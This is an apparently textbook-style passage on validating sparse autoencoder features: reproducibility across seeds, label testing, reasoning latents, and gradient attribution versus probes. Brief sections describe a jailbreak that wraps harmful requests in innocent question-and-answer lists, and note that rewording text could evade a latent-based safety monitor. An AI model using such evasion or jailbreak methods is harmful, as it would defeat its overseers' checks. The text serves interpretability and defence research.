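Checking uniqueness requires a different test. Testers call an exam reliable if a student would get about the same score on two versions of it. A trained SAE is reliable in a narrow sense, because the same activations always produce the same latents. It is less clear how many of the same latents a second SAE would contain.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, was different. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers needed a rule for matching them:

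1. Pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, so that the average cosine similarity of their encoder weights is as high as possible.
2. Do the same for the decoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, they shared 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs trained on the smaller model with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents looked interpretable. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 in a test of how well it predicted the latent's activity.

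Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging picture. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, using a looser rule that compares only decoder directions. The average latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it does so in at most 5 per cent. The results depended heavily on the type of SAE:

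| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK (keeps the k largest activations) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

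Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The unstable latents were also more likely to respond to word fragments. The subspaces they spanned reappeared after retraining, even though individual unstable latents rarely did.

High stability does not show that latents cover their concepts. Every run minimises the same loss, so if a gap at "short" lowers that loss, the gap may well appear every time. ReLU SAEs were the most stable type here, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs trained with the same kind of penalty. Low stability is more informative as a warning. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The labels could still score highly, but the share of stable latents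 collapsed.

Common quality measures can miss the problem too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of data. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but by Paulo and Belrose's rule it shared only 29 per cent of its latents with the other SAE. For an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the share was 2 per cent. In another pair of SAEs, the best match for a latent about medical topics was one for mathematical expressions and code. Copying labels from an old SAE to the closest latents in a retrained one could therefore mislabel some of them.

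For ablation, the effect of the edit also needs to recur when the SAE is retrained with another seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on vision models. Li ablated a latent in one SAE, separately ablated its match in an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

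Latents with similar weights did not always have similar effects. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 still failed. Splitting of the first latent among several others rarely explained the poor matches. Li tried to reproduce the first latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE, and this produced a match for at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs in any setting. So even if two dictionaries span the same subspace, a user may be unable to repeat an edit from one using the other. Whether this is equally common in language models remains to be tested.

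### Groups of latents and nested dictionaries

The simplest response to splitting is to use several latents together, as in the 1,000-token example. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a feature family as latents that tend to activate together, but describes the latents produced by a split as hardly overlapping. A search for latents that activate together would therefore miss the three error latents. It would be better for the company to search with labelled bugs, choosing the group on one set and measuring recall on another. It could also train a probe on those examples and would then need to compare the group's performance with the probe's.

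Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training instead. Bussmann and colleagues arranged 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest containing the first 2,048. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activations without help from later latents. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, training minimises

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents, while a limit on the number of active latents keeps the SAE sparse.

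This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On "short", the activations are f₁ + f₂. If the "starts with S" latent fires, the smallest dictionary's squared error is 1, because only f₂ is missing. If it does not fire, the error is 2, and the "short" latent cannot reduce it because it isn't in that dictionary. The penalty does not apply when both latents first appear in the same dictionary.

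With about 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same size. It needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the standard SAE. It was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and its latents were about as easy to label. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for detection and ablation. The absorption figures cover only first letters, so the company would still have to measure recall on its own bugs.

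Switching to a smaller dictionary to avoid gaps may produce latents that mix two concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with fewer latents than there are underlying features merges features that tend to occur together, and that narrower SAEs do this more. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow by design, so the paper proposes a modified version.

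Newer designs address absorption in other ways. *C²R* (2026) adds a loss term that encourages an SAE to choose latents consistently across a batch of examples, and reports much less splitting and absorption without reducing reconstruction quality. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds the hierarchy of general and specific concepts into the dictionary.

To make latents more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE, which they then trained briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and contained far more stable latents. The method requires several training runs instead of one, and it doesn't remove gaps that recur in every run.

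### Validating each dictionary for its own use

Even if no dictionary is canonical, several different ones might be useful. Paulo and Belrose take this view, describing an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. For example, two SAEs could divide bugs among their latents differently and both support a bug alarm with a recall of 0.95.

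This is a good reply for detection and control, but it requires separate evidence for each dictionary. If the company updates its model and trains a new SAE, latent 41,207 may have no counterpart, or its counterpart may miss different bugs. The company would have to find the right latents again and repeat its recall and ablation tests. A high overall score for the new dictionary would not replace those tests, since Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries with similar scores can share few latents. They recommend explicitly checking reproducibility when researchers study individual latents scientifically.

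The reply is weaker when the goal is explanation. If a latent for type errors appears in only one of ten retrained SAEs, the company has little basis for saying that the model has a separate unit for type errors.

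## Testing whether the label is right

Latent 41,207 fires on misspelled names, and in the company's sample 95 per cent of those firings are on real errors. "Errors in code" may still be the wrong label, because the latent might respond to any unusual spelling in a program, whether or not it is a mistake. Nearly every unusual spelling in this sample is a typo, so both labels fit the firings almost equally well. If the latent does respond to unusual spelling, it would also fire on correct names in the code of a customer whose programmers shorten every name to four letters. An engineer who took each of those firings to mean that the model had detected a bug would often be wrong.

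### Why the strongest passages prove little

A latent's label is based on the passages where it fires most strongly, so those passages will nearly always fit the label. New passages that activate the latent as strongly are a slightly better test, but they cannot reveal a label that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit in a vision model that fires on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" would fit every picture the unit fires on, so testing only those pictures would not reveal that the label is too broad.

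| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that activate the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. Someone who looks only at the pictures that activate the unit can't tell whether the label should be "pet" or "animal".

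Oikarinen and colleagues took correct labels and made them worse by removing half of the cases that fit or adding cases that don't. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. Only five of 18 metrics passed, including overlap, correlation and the F1 score. Metrics that mix top-activating passages with random ones failed, and the automated interpretability score uses a similar mix. Suppose a latent fires only on misspelled names in programs, and its label is "computer code". If 2 per cent of random passages contain code, a judge using that label would correctly classify all 4 activating passages and about 9.8 of the 10 random ones, for a score of 0.99.

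Broad labels also don't identify a specific latent. McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that many latents can have the same explanation. A user who searches a dictionary for "computer code" may therefore find dozens of latents and have no reason to prefer one.

### Passages that could prove a label wrong

A better test uses passages for which the proposed label and its rivals imply different activity. Some of these can be found among the passages that activate the latent only weakly. Suppose a latent fires strongly on 50 passages, all of which fit the label, and weakly on 950, of which 380 fit. The label would fit all of the top 20 passages but only 43 per cent of the full 1,000. A detector with a high threshold could ignore the weak firings, but they would mislead an engineer who treats any activity as a sign of the concept.

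Near misses are texts that use words associated with the concept but don't contain the concept. For the company, these would include working code that handles exceptions, or a comment saying that someone has fixed a bug. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) observes that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and proposes testing them on sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do.

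The opposite check needs passages that have the concept without its usual words, such as a tidy program that adds up the wrong column. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) automates something close to this. A language model is given 15 passages that activate a latent and writes 10 similar ones, and the test counts how many of the new passages also activate it. For some latents that looked easy to interpret, few did. In preliminary experiments, adding the latent's automatically generated label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it, so at least some of those labels were misleading.

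The company can also reuse the bugs it found through failed tests to check the label, since nobody used the latent to choose them. If the same language model writes and judges the label, this independent data helps protect against it making the same errors in both steps.

One careful study from 2024 shows how these checks work together. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined a latent with the label "board induction". If a word came just before "board" earlier in the text, the latent should fire when that word appears again. The researchers considered two rival labels:

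- The latent might respond to repetition in general. But on random text that repeats, it fired only where "board" was due.
- It might fire whenever the model expects "board" next. But it stayed silent after a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", until the researchers edited the prompt to include the repetition.

They also looked at cases where the pattern was present but the latent did not fire. In most of these, "board" was clearly not going to come next, so the original label was close but slightly too broad.

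### The reasoning features

Labels like "reasoning" are much harder to check, because text that contains reasoning also has a recognisable style. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such labels in a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They began as earlier researchers had, by comparing a latent's activity on two kinds of text. The reasoning text consisted of worked answers to hard mathematics problems or to general questions, and the ordinary text came mostly from the web. For each latent they took its highest activity in each 64-token passage and calculated

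d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

They kept the 100 latents with the highest d in each of 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The average d in these groups ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which are fairly large differences by the usual conventions.

Next they found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages, typically three in a passage of 64 tokens. With the most effective way of inserting them, between 45 and 90 per cent of candidates, depending on the combination, became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Of the 1,400 pooled results, 74 per cent rose by at least 0.2 and 44 per cent by at least 0.8. The larger effects are stronger evidence, because a rise of 0.2 is small and a latent could respond to both the words and the reasoning. The results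 also varied by model, and on Gemma 2 2B only 1 or 2 candidates in 100 showed a large effect.

That left the candidates that did not respond to words alone. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each combination, 248 in all, and had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to break the label:

1. Gemini reads passages that strongly activate the latent and proposes what it responds to.
2. It writes five passages that fit the proposal but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that keep the meaning and change the wording.
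3. A passage without reasoning counts against the label if the latent reaches half of its highest activity on reasoning text. A paraphrase counts if the activity stays below a twentieth of that highest value.
4. The process stops after three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds, and Gemini gives a verdict.

Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. One latent fired on a passage about dividing 17 candies between two children, beginning "First, I should consider the division itself." It also fired on instructions for assembling a bookshelf, written in the same "I need to determine" style. It did not fire on a paraphrase with the same division written in impersonal sentences. Gemini described the latent as responding to a first-person narrator announcing the next step.

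The paraphrases are stronger evidence than the false alarms. Someone working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf is arguably reasoning, so some of the supposed false alarms may be correct activations. A few paraphrases are also doubtful, because they state a conclusion without the steps that led to it. Gemini also had up to 50 tries at each kind of counterexample and then judged the results itself. A useful control would be to run the same search on latents with undisputed labels and count how many pass. Even so, the candy example is hard to explain if the latent represents division or any kind of reasoning.

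Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B, adding twice each latent's highest activity. They describe the effects as minimal, but their own figures show large drops for two of the three:

| Latent | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

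No latent improved either score, but there were drops, so "no effect" would be the wrong summary. The drops don't show that the label is right, because steering the model strongly in almost any direction might damage its answers.

The paper offers a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour style over substance. Suppose that the activations on reasoning text contain a cue of strength a along one direction, such as the one for "wait", and that the reasoning itself has typical strength b, spread evenly over n other directions. With a sparsity penalty of weight λ, the best code keeps the cue at strength a − λ/2, provided that a is larger than λ/2. The share of the reasoning's squared strength that survives is, on average, at most

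√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and n = 100, the cue keeps 80 per cent of its strength, while at most 5.4 per cent of the reasoning's squared strength survives. With n = 400, less than 0.01 per cent survives. Each direction carries so little of the reasoning that activating a latent for it increases the training loss. But this assumes that reasoning is spread thinly, so it shows how the result could arise, not that it did arise this way. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many latents, which tests of single latents would miss.

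### How far back a latent's activity depends on the text

Inserting words and writing paraphrases takes work for every latent. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, published a cheaper measure in August 2026. They calculate how strongly the latent's activity z at one token depends on each token up to and including that one. If xₜ is the vector with which the model first represents token t, then

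J(t) = ‖∂z/∂xₜ‖², p(t) = J(t) / Σₛ J(s), H = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

H is the latent's nonlocality in bits, averaged over its 32 strongest firings. It is 0 if only one token matters and 3 if eight tokens matter equally. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the name "Robert" was near the bottom of the scale, and a latent for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0.

Lin and colleagues compared nonlocality with word insertion on reasoning candidates from a small DeepSeek model. In pairs of one candidate that responded strongly to inserted words and one that did not, the second had higher nonlocality 73 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The link between nonlocality and surviving paraphrase was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Average nonlocality was also close in the two groups, at 4.0 to 4.4 bits for candidates that responded strongly to inserted words and 4.6 to 4.7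 bits for those that did not, so no cut-off separates them cleanly.

Nonlocality also measures how much of the text a latent depends on, not what the latent represents. A latent that tracks the layout of a whole page could score as high as one that tracks the page's argument. A low score is therefore good evidence against an abstract label such as "deception", but a high score is only consistent with that label, and would also be consistent with "sarcasm".

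The measure has already corrected one plausible story. Some jailbreaks hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking wrapper, such as a list of innocent questions and answers. An earlier group had selected latents that differed most between plain harmful requests and wrapped ones, and found that steering with them made the model resist such attacks. It would be natural to suppose that these latents recognise harm. When Lin and colleagues repeated the selection, 21 of the 25 latents had a nonlocality of zero, because they fired almost exclusively on the very first token of the plain request. Simply checking where they fired would have shown this too. The researchers then steered with each group separately:

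| Steering | Size of the push | Wrapped attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% |
| All 25 latents | 3.19 | 88.7% |
| The 21 first-token latents | 2.04 | 91.1% |
| The other 4 | 2.40 | 50.4% |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% |

The first-token latents produced all of the improvement. But a push in a random direction, as large as the one from all 25 latents, gave about 70 per cent as much improvement as they did, so the rise from 51.1 to 88.7 per cent is much weaker evidence about those latents than it seems.

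### What random models and random directions can score

Interpretability scores need a similar comparison with chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model, labels for the random copy's latents scored about as well in the fuzzing test as labels for the trained model's latents, but in the smallest models the trained version did better. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise, so that a repeated token no longer had the same vector each time.

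The labels for the random models may have been correct. A random network's activations still carry information about the input word, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on "the", and "the word 'the'" is then a correct label. Heap and colleagues found that in later layers, latents from random models mostly still responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models responded to more varied tokens. A high score can therefore show that a label describes when a latent fires without showing that the model learned the concept. An accurate description of the firing may be enough for a detector, but an explanation usually also requires evidence of learning.

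*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. In its most successful baseline, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. It also came close to trained SAEs at classifying text with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and did as well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

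This baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some unrelated target, which is high in 2,304 dimensions. Training could also adjust the encoder. Stricter baselines did worse. Fact editing scored 0.57 to 0.62 with completely fixed random decoder directions, and only about 30 per cent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7 when the encoder directions were random and fixed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs, which seems right. Someone who reports a score of 0.90 should also report what a partly random SAE gets on the same test.

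### False discoveries among thousands of latents

Searching a large dictionary creates a further risk. If a researcher tests 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.01, about 328 would pass even if none had a real link. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits such errors with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but carry no extra information about sentiment. A classifier receives both sets, and each latent j gets the statistic

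Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its copy|

A latent with no real link is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive ones arose by chance. The method picks the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This method keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 10 per cent. Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and selected 129 of the latents.

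His conclusion that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious doesn't follow, because a latent can also fail when the sample is too small or when another latent carries the same information. The guarantee also depends on modelling the latents as normally distributed, which is doubtful for values that are often exactly zero. And the test checks whether a latent is linked to sentiment, not whether its label is accurate. A latent for the word "boring" could easily pass even though the label "negative sentiment" would be too broad for it. Khera's method, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, instead controls false discoveries for ablation effects and lets researchers stop collecting data at any time. It too can show that a latent matters without showing what it represents.

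### Broader than the label, even after steering and ablation

Suppose researchers find a latent for "malicious cyber planning". It separates malicious requests from ordinary ones almost perfectly, amplifying it produces attack plans, and ablating it prevents them. Someone later discovers that it also fires on compiler optimisation, legitimate vulnerability research and capture-the-flag contests, in which people break into practice systems. The original results still hold, but the latent may represent long, technical planning in general, of which planning a cyberattack is one example.

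Steering and ablation cannot rule out the possibility that the feature represents a general ability, because changing that ability also changes everything that depends on it. Researchers would have to test the alternative explanations directly, using benign requests for debugging, malware analysis and reverse engineering.

The difference could make most of a safety monitor's alarms false. Imagine 10,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious, 1,000 are legitimate technical projects and the rest are ordinary. The latent fires on 9 of the malicious requests, 600 of the technical ones and 9 of the ordinary ones. A test without any technical projects would produce 18 alarms, half of them correct, but in use only 9 of the 618 alarms, or 1.5 per cent, would be correct. Ablating the latent for everyone might also make the model worse at the legitimate technical projects.

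### Which uses tolerate a loose label

A precise label matters most when a feature is used to explain a model, because the label is then the conclusion. "This latent responds to first-person planning phrases" is still a worthwhile finding, even if the researcher had hoped to find a latent for reasoning.

Detection can work with an imprecise label as long as the inputs resemble those in the test. For example, a latent that activates on planning phrases could be good at sorting worked solutions from web pages. It would be a poor choice if people had a reason to evade it, since rewording the text could be enough to avoid detection. An operator who expects adversaries or a new population of users needs to test the latent on near misses and paraphrases, which a routine sorting task could do without.

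A wrong label matters less when a feature is used for control, provided that someone has measured the effect. The first-token latents improved the model's resistance to wrapped attacks even though they did not detect harm. The label still matters, because an operator who believes that the defence detects harmful intent has little reason to retest it after changing how prompts begin, and that change might break it.

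The trial on 1,000 requests could therefore justify zeroing latent 41,207 whatever the right label is. But before the company shows customers a message saying the assistant has noticed a bug, it should check whether the latent activates on correct code full of four-letter names.

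## Testing whether activation evidence predicts the effect of an intervention

Suppose the company ignores labels and looks for a latent it can turn off so that its assistant writes fewer bugs. Its dictionary has 65,536 latents, so testing each one on 1,000 requests would take more than 65 million runs. Testing only the latents whose activity correlates with buggy code would take far fewer, but the latents that best predict bugs often aren't the ones that affect them.

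### Good predictors can be poor controls

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this problem the predict/control discrepancy. Several groups had found that the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour differed from the best direction for steering it. School districts face a similar problem when a readiness test predicts which children will do well in kindergarten but not which would benefit from starting later.

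Wattenberg and Viégas suggest one way the discrepancy could arise. Suppose a layer copies information about the previous word into the current word's activations, along a new direction. The activations now contain two signals about toxic language, a for the current word and b for the previous one. Suppose also that the toxicity of the next word is 0.8a + 0.2b, and that toxic words come in runs, so a and b are always equal. A probe that reads only b then predicts toxicity perfectly, but setting b to zero reduces toxicity by only a fifth. An SAE might represent the two signals as two latents with the same label, and the user would have to experiment to find the right combination. They offer this as a plausibility argument, and how often real networks work this way is an open question.

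The obvious remedy is to test features by intervening on them. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) propose the intervention success rate, which measures how often editing a feature has the effect its label predicts. For example, turning up a feature labelled "references to Paris" should make the model mention Paris more often. They found that the rate varied a good deal between features and between models. Measuring it also requires running the model for each feature, which the company hoped to avoid.

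### Estimating an effect from the gradient

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) study an estimate that requires less computation and give an example of why it is needed. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a method that scores each latent's importance from activations and outputs alone, selected 39 latents for questions of this kind. Zeroing the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although the second edit was only a quarter as large.

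We can't tell from this example how common such cases are. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results. Their rule admitted only cases where their own selection method had a larger effect than FDFI's, and this was the only case that qualified. On similar prompts, zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 for Lebanon and 0.007 for Italy.

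Their estimate is called the intervention attribution:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

H is the model's activations at every token after the first, and Δ(H) is the edit. F(H) is the output as a single number, here the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. The gradient ∇F(H) is the rate at which F changes with each activation. The sum of each rate times the edit to that activation estimates the effect on one prompt, and E averages these estimates over prompts.

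Zeroing latent j subtracts zⱼdⱼ at each token. Suppose the latent is active on only one token, with an activity of 4, and the output falls by 0.05 for each unit added along its decoder direction. The estimated effect of zeroing it is −4 × (−0.05) = 0.2. In the Turkish example, the estimated change was 0.012 for the top-ranked latent and the actual change was 0.015. For the other latent, the estimate was 0.224 and the actual change was 0.201.

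A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for a prompt. The company could then estimate the effect of zeroing each of its 65,536 latents by simple multiplication. Interpretability researchers already used this shortcut, called attribution patching. Guo and colleagues' contribution is to treat the estimate as what activation evidence would have to predict, and to work out when that evidence fails to predict it.

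### Why activation data can leave the effect undetermined

Suppose two prompts produce activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs of 1 and 3. The rules F(x) = x₁, F(x) = x₁ + 100x₂ and F(x) = x₁ − 100x₂ all fit these data, because x₂ is 0 for both prompts. Any correlation, significance test or probe on these data gives the same result under all three rules. But adding 1 to x₂ changes the output by 0, 100 or −100, depending on which rule is true.

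Guo and colleagues' proof generalises this. Let V be the set of directions that one can build from differences between the observed activations, and let ζ be any vector perpendicular to V. Take one observed activation x₁ and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

The added term is zero at every observed activation, so F and F_ζ produce identical data. The average effect of an edit differs between them by ūᵀζ, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, we can choose ζ to make the average effect any number, so the data determine neither its size nor its sign.

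In the experiments, typically more than 99.9 per cent of a steering edit's length lay outside V. That was almost inevitable, because Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no group had more than 11 prompts, so V has at most 10 dimensions. The activations at a single token have between 768 and 4,096. A much larger and more varied sample could cover every direction, in which case this proof would not apply. Guo and colleagues note that a small observed span does not imply that the full population of activations is equally limited.

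The proof also allows for a very wide range of possible networks, while the researcher has one particular network and can easily compute its gradient. The proof is a good argument for computing the gradient, but it doesn't show that activation statistics are uninformative in practice. Whether they are depends on how large the errors are.

### Three sources of error

A correlation does not say how much an edit will change the output, but a linear probe does. If the output rises by 0.3 for each unit of a latent's score, and the edit lowers the score by 2, the probe implies a change of −0.6. Call this implied change ρ. Guo and colleagues prove that its difference from the attribution always splits into three terms:

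ρ − α = s + c − e

Let γ be the average gradient, and let v be the change in all the activations that normally accompanies the edit's change in the probe's score. The terms are then:

- **Stein residual**, s = ρ − vᵀγ. This compares the slope of the probe's line across prompts with the model's average slope at each prompt. It is zero if the output is a straight-line function of the activations.
- **Omitted-variable term**, c = (v − ū)ᵀγ. Other activations normally move with the probe's score, but the edit leaves them alone. This is what went wrong in the toxicity example.
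- **Edit-gradient covariance**, e = E[(Δ(H) − ū)ᵀ(∇F(H) − γ)]. The edit may be largest on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. This term is zero for additive steering, which makes the same edit every time, but it can matter for ablation.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column of the table adds the change that the edit would really cause.

| Term responsible | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe, ρ | Attribution, α | Actual change |
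|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two equal numbers | The second number | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe matches the actual change exactly, while the attribution is twice as large. The slope is 1 at x = 2 but shrinks as x falls towards 0, so multiplying the starting slope by the whole distance overestimates the change. The three terms account for the difference between a probe and the attribution, which is only an estimate of the edit's effect.

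One of these errors is especially common with SAEs. Researchers often fit a probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt, but many latents fire only on earlier tokens. If a latent never fires on the last token, the probe implies that zeroing it will have no effect, whatever the real effect is. Guo and colleagues found that 29 to 37 per cent of the latents that FDFI selected on GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models had a negligible implied change but a non-negligible attribution, almost always for this reason. Averaging a latent's activity over all the tokens mostly fixed this problem, but the probes still overstated the effects.

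### How well the estimates matched real edits

Guo and colleagues ran the experiments on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE at one layer of each. The prompts were short, had a known answer and covered 11 tasks, including capital cities, antonyms, the last letter of a word and two-digit subtraction. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to test them.

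They first selected the latents with the largest probe slopes and steered each one by a small amount. The attribution was closer to the actual effect than the probe was for all 380 combinations of latent and task. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large, presumably because the slope of a probe with a single input also reflects everything that varies with that input. This was an easy test for the attribution, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent.

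Zeroing one latent at a time was a harder test. For each prompt, Guo and colleagues compared the actual change with the gradient's prediction and the probe's:

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with actual change, gradient | Correlation with actual change, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
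| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probes score below chance largely because a prediction of no change counts as a wrong sign. A related comparison uses average effects instead of single prompts. The probe and the attribution both gave a non-negligible figure for 331 combinations of latent and task, and their signs agreed in 217 of these, or 66 per cent. So probes do better than chance when they predict a change, but a user who relied on them would still often adjust a latent in the wrong direction. The gradient nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but on the Gemma models it predicted the size much less reliably.

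The gradient also becomes less accurate as the edit grows. When Guo and colleagues steered FDFI's latents by their highest observed activity, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24 per cent of the latents, depending on the model. At five times that activity, it was off by that much for 65 to 74 per cent. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum, and a gradient at the starting point would probably be a poor predictor of the result. The estimate is more promising for zeroing a latent, which only removes activity that is already there.

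Guo and colleagues also used some prompts to choose sets of up to ten latents, then zeroed those latents on other prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, zeroing sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than zeroing sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. Attribution's sets also had a larger effect than FDFI's in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was uncertain enough that there may be no difference. A larger effect isn't necessarily better. The edit in the Turkish example helped the model, but another edit of the same size might have hurt it.

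The company's problem differs from these experiments because whether a function passes its tests depends on hundreds of tokens, and a pass-or-fail result has no gradient. The company would therefore need a stand-in, such as the log-probability of a correct line minus that of a buggy one. Nobody can infer from results on questions about capitals how well an estimate based on that stand-in would predict the number of failed functions.

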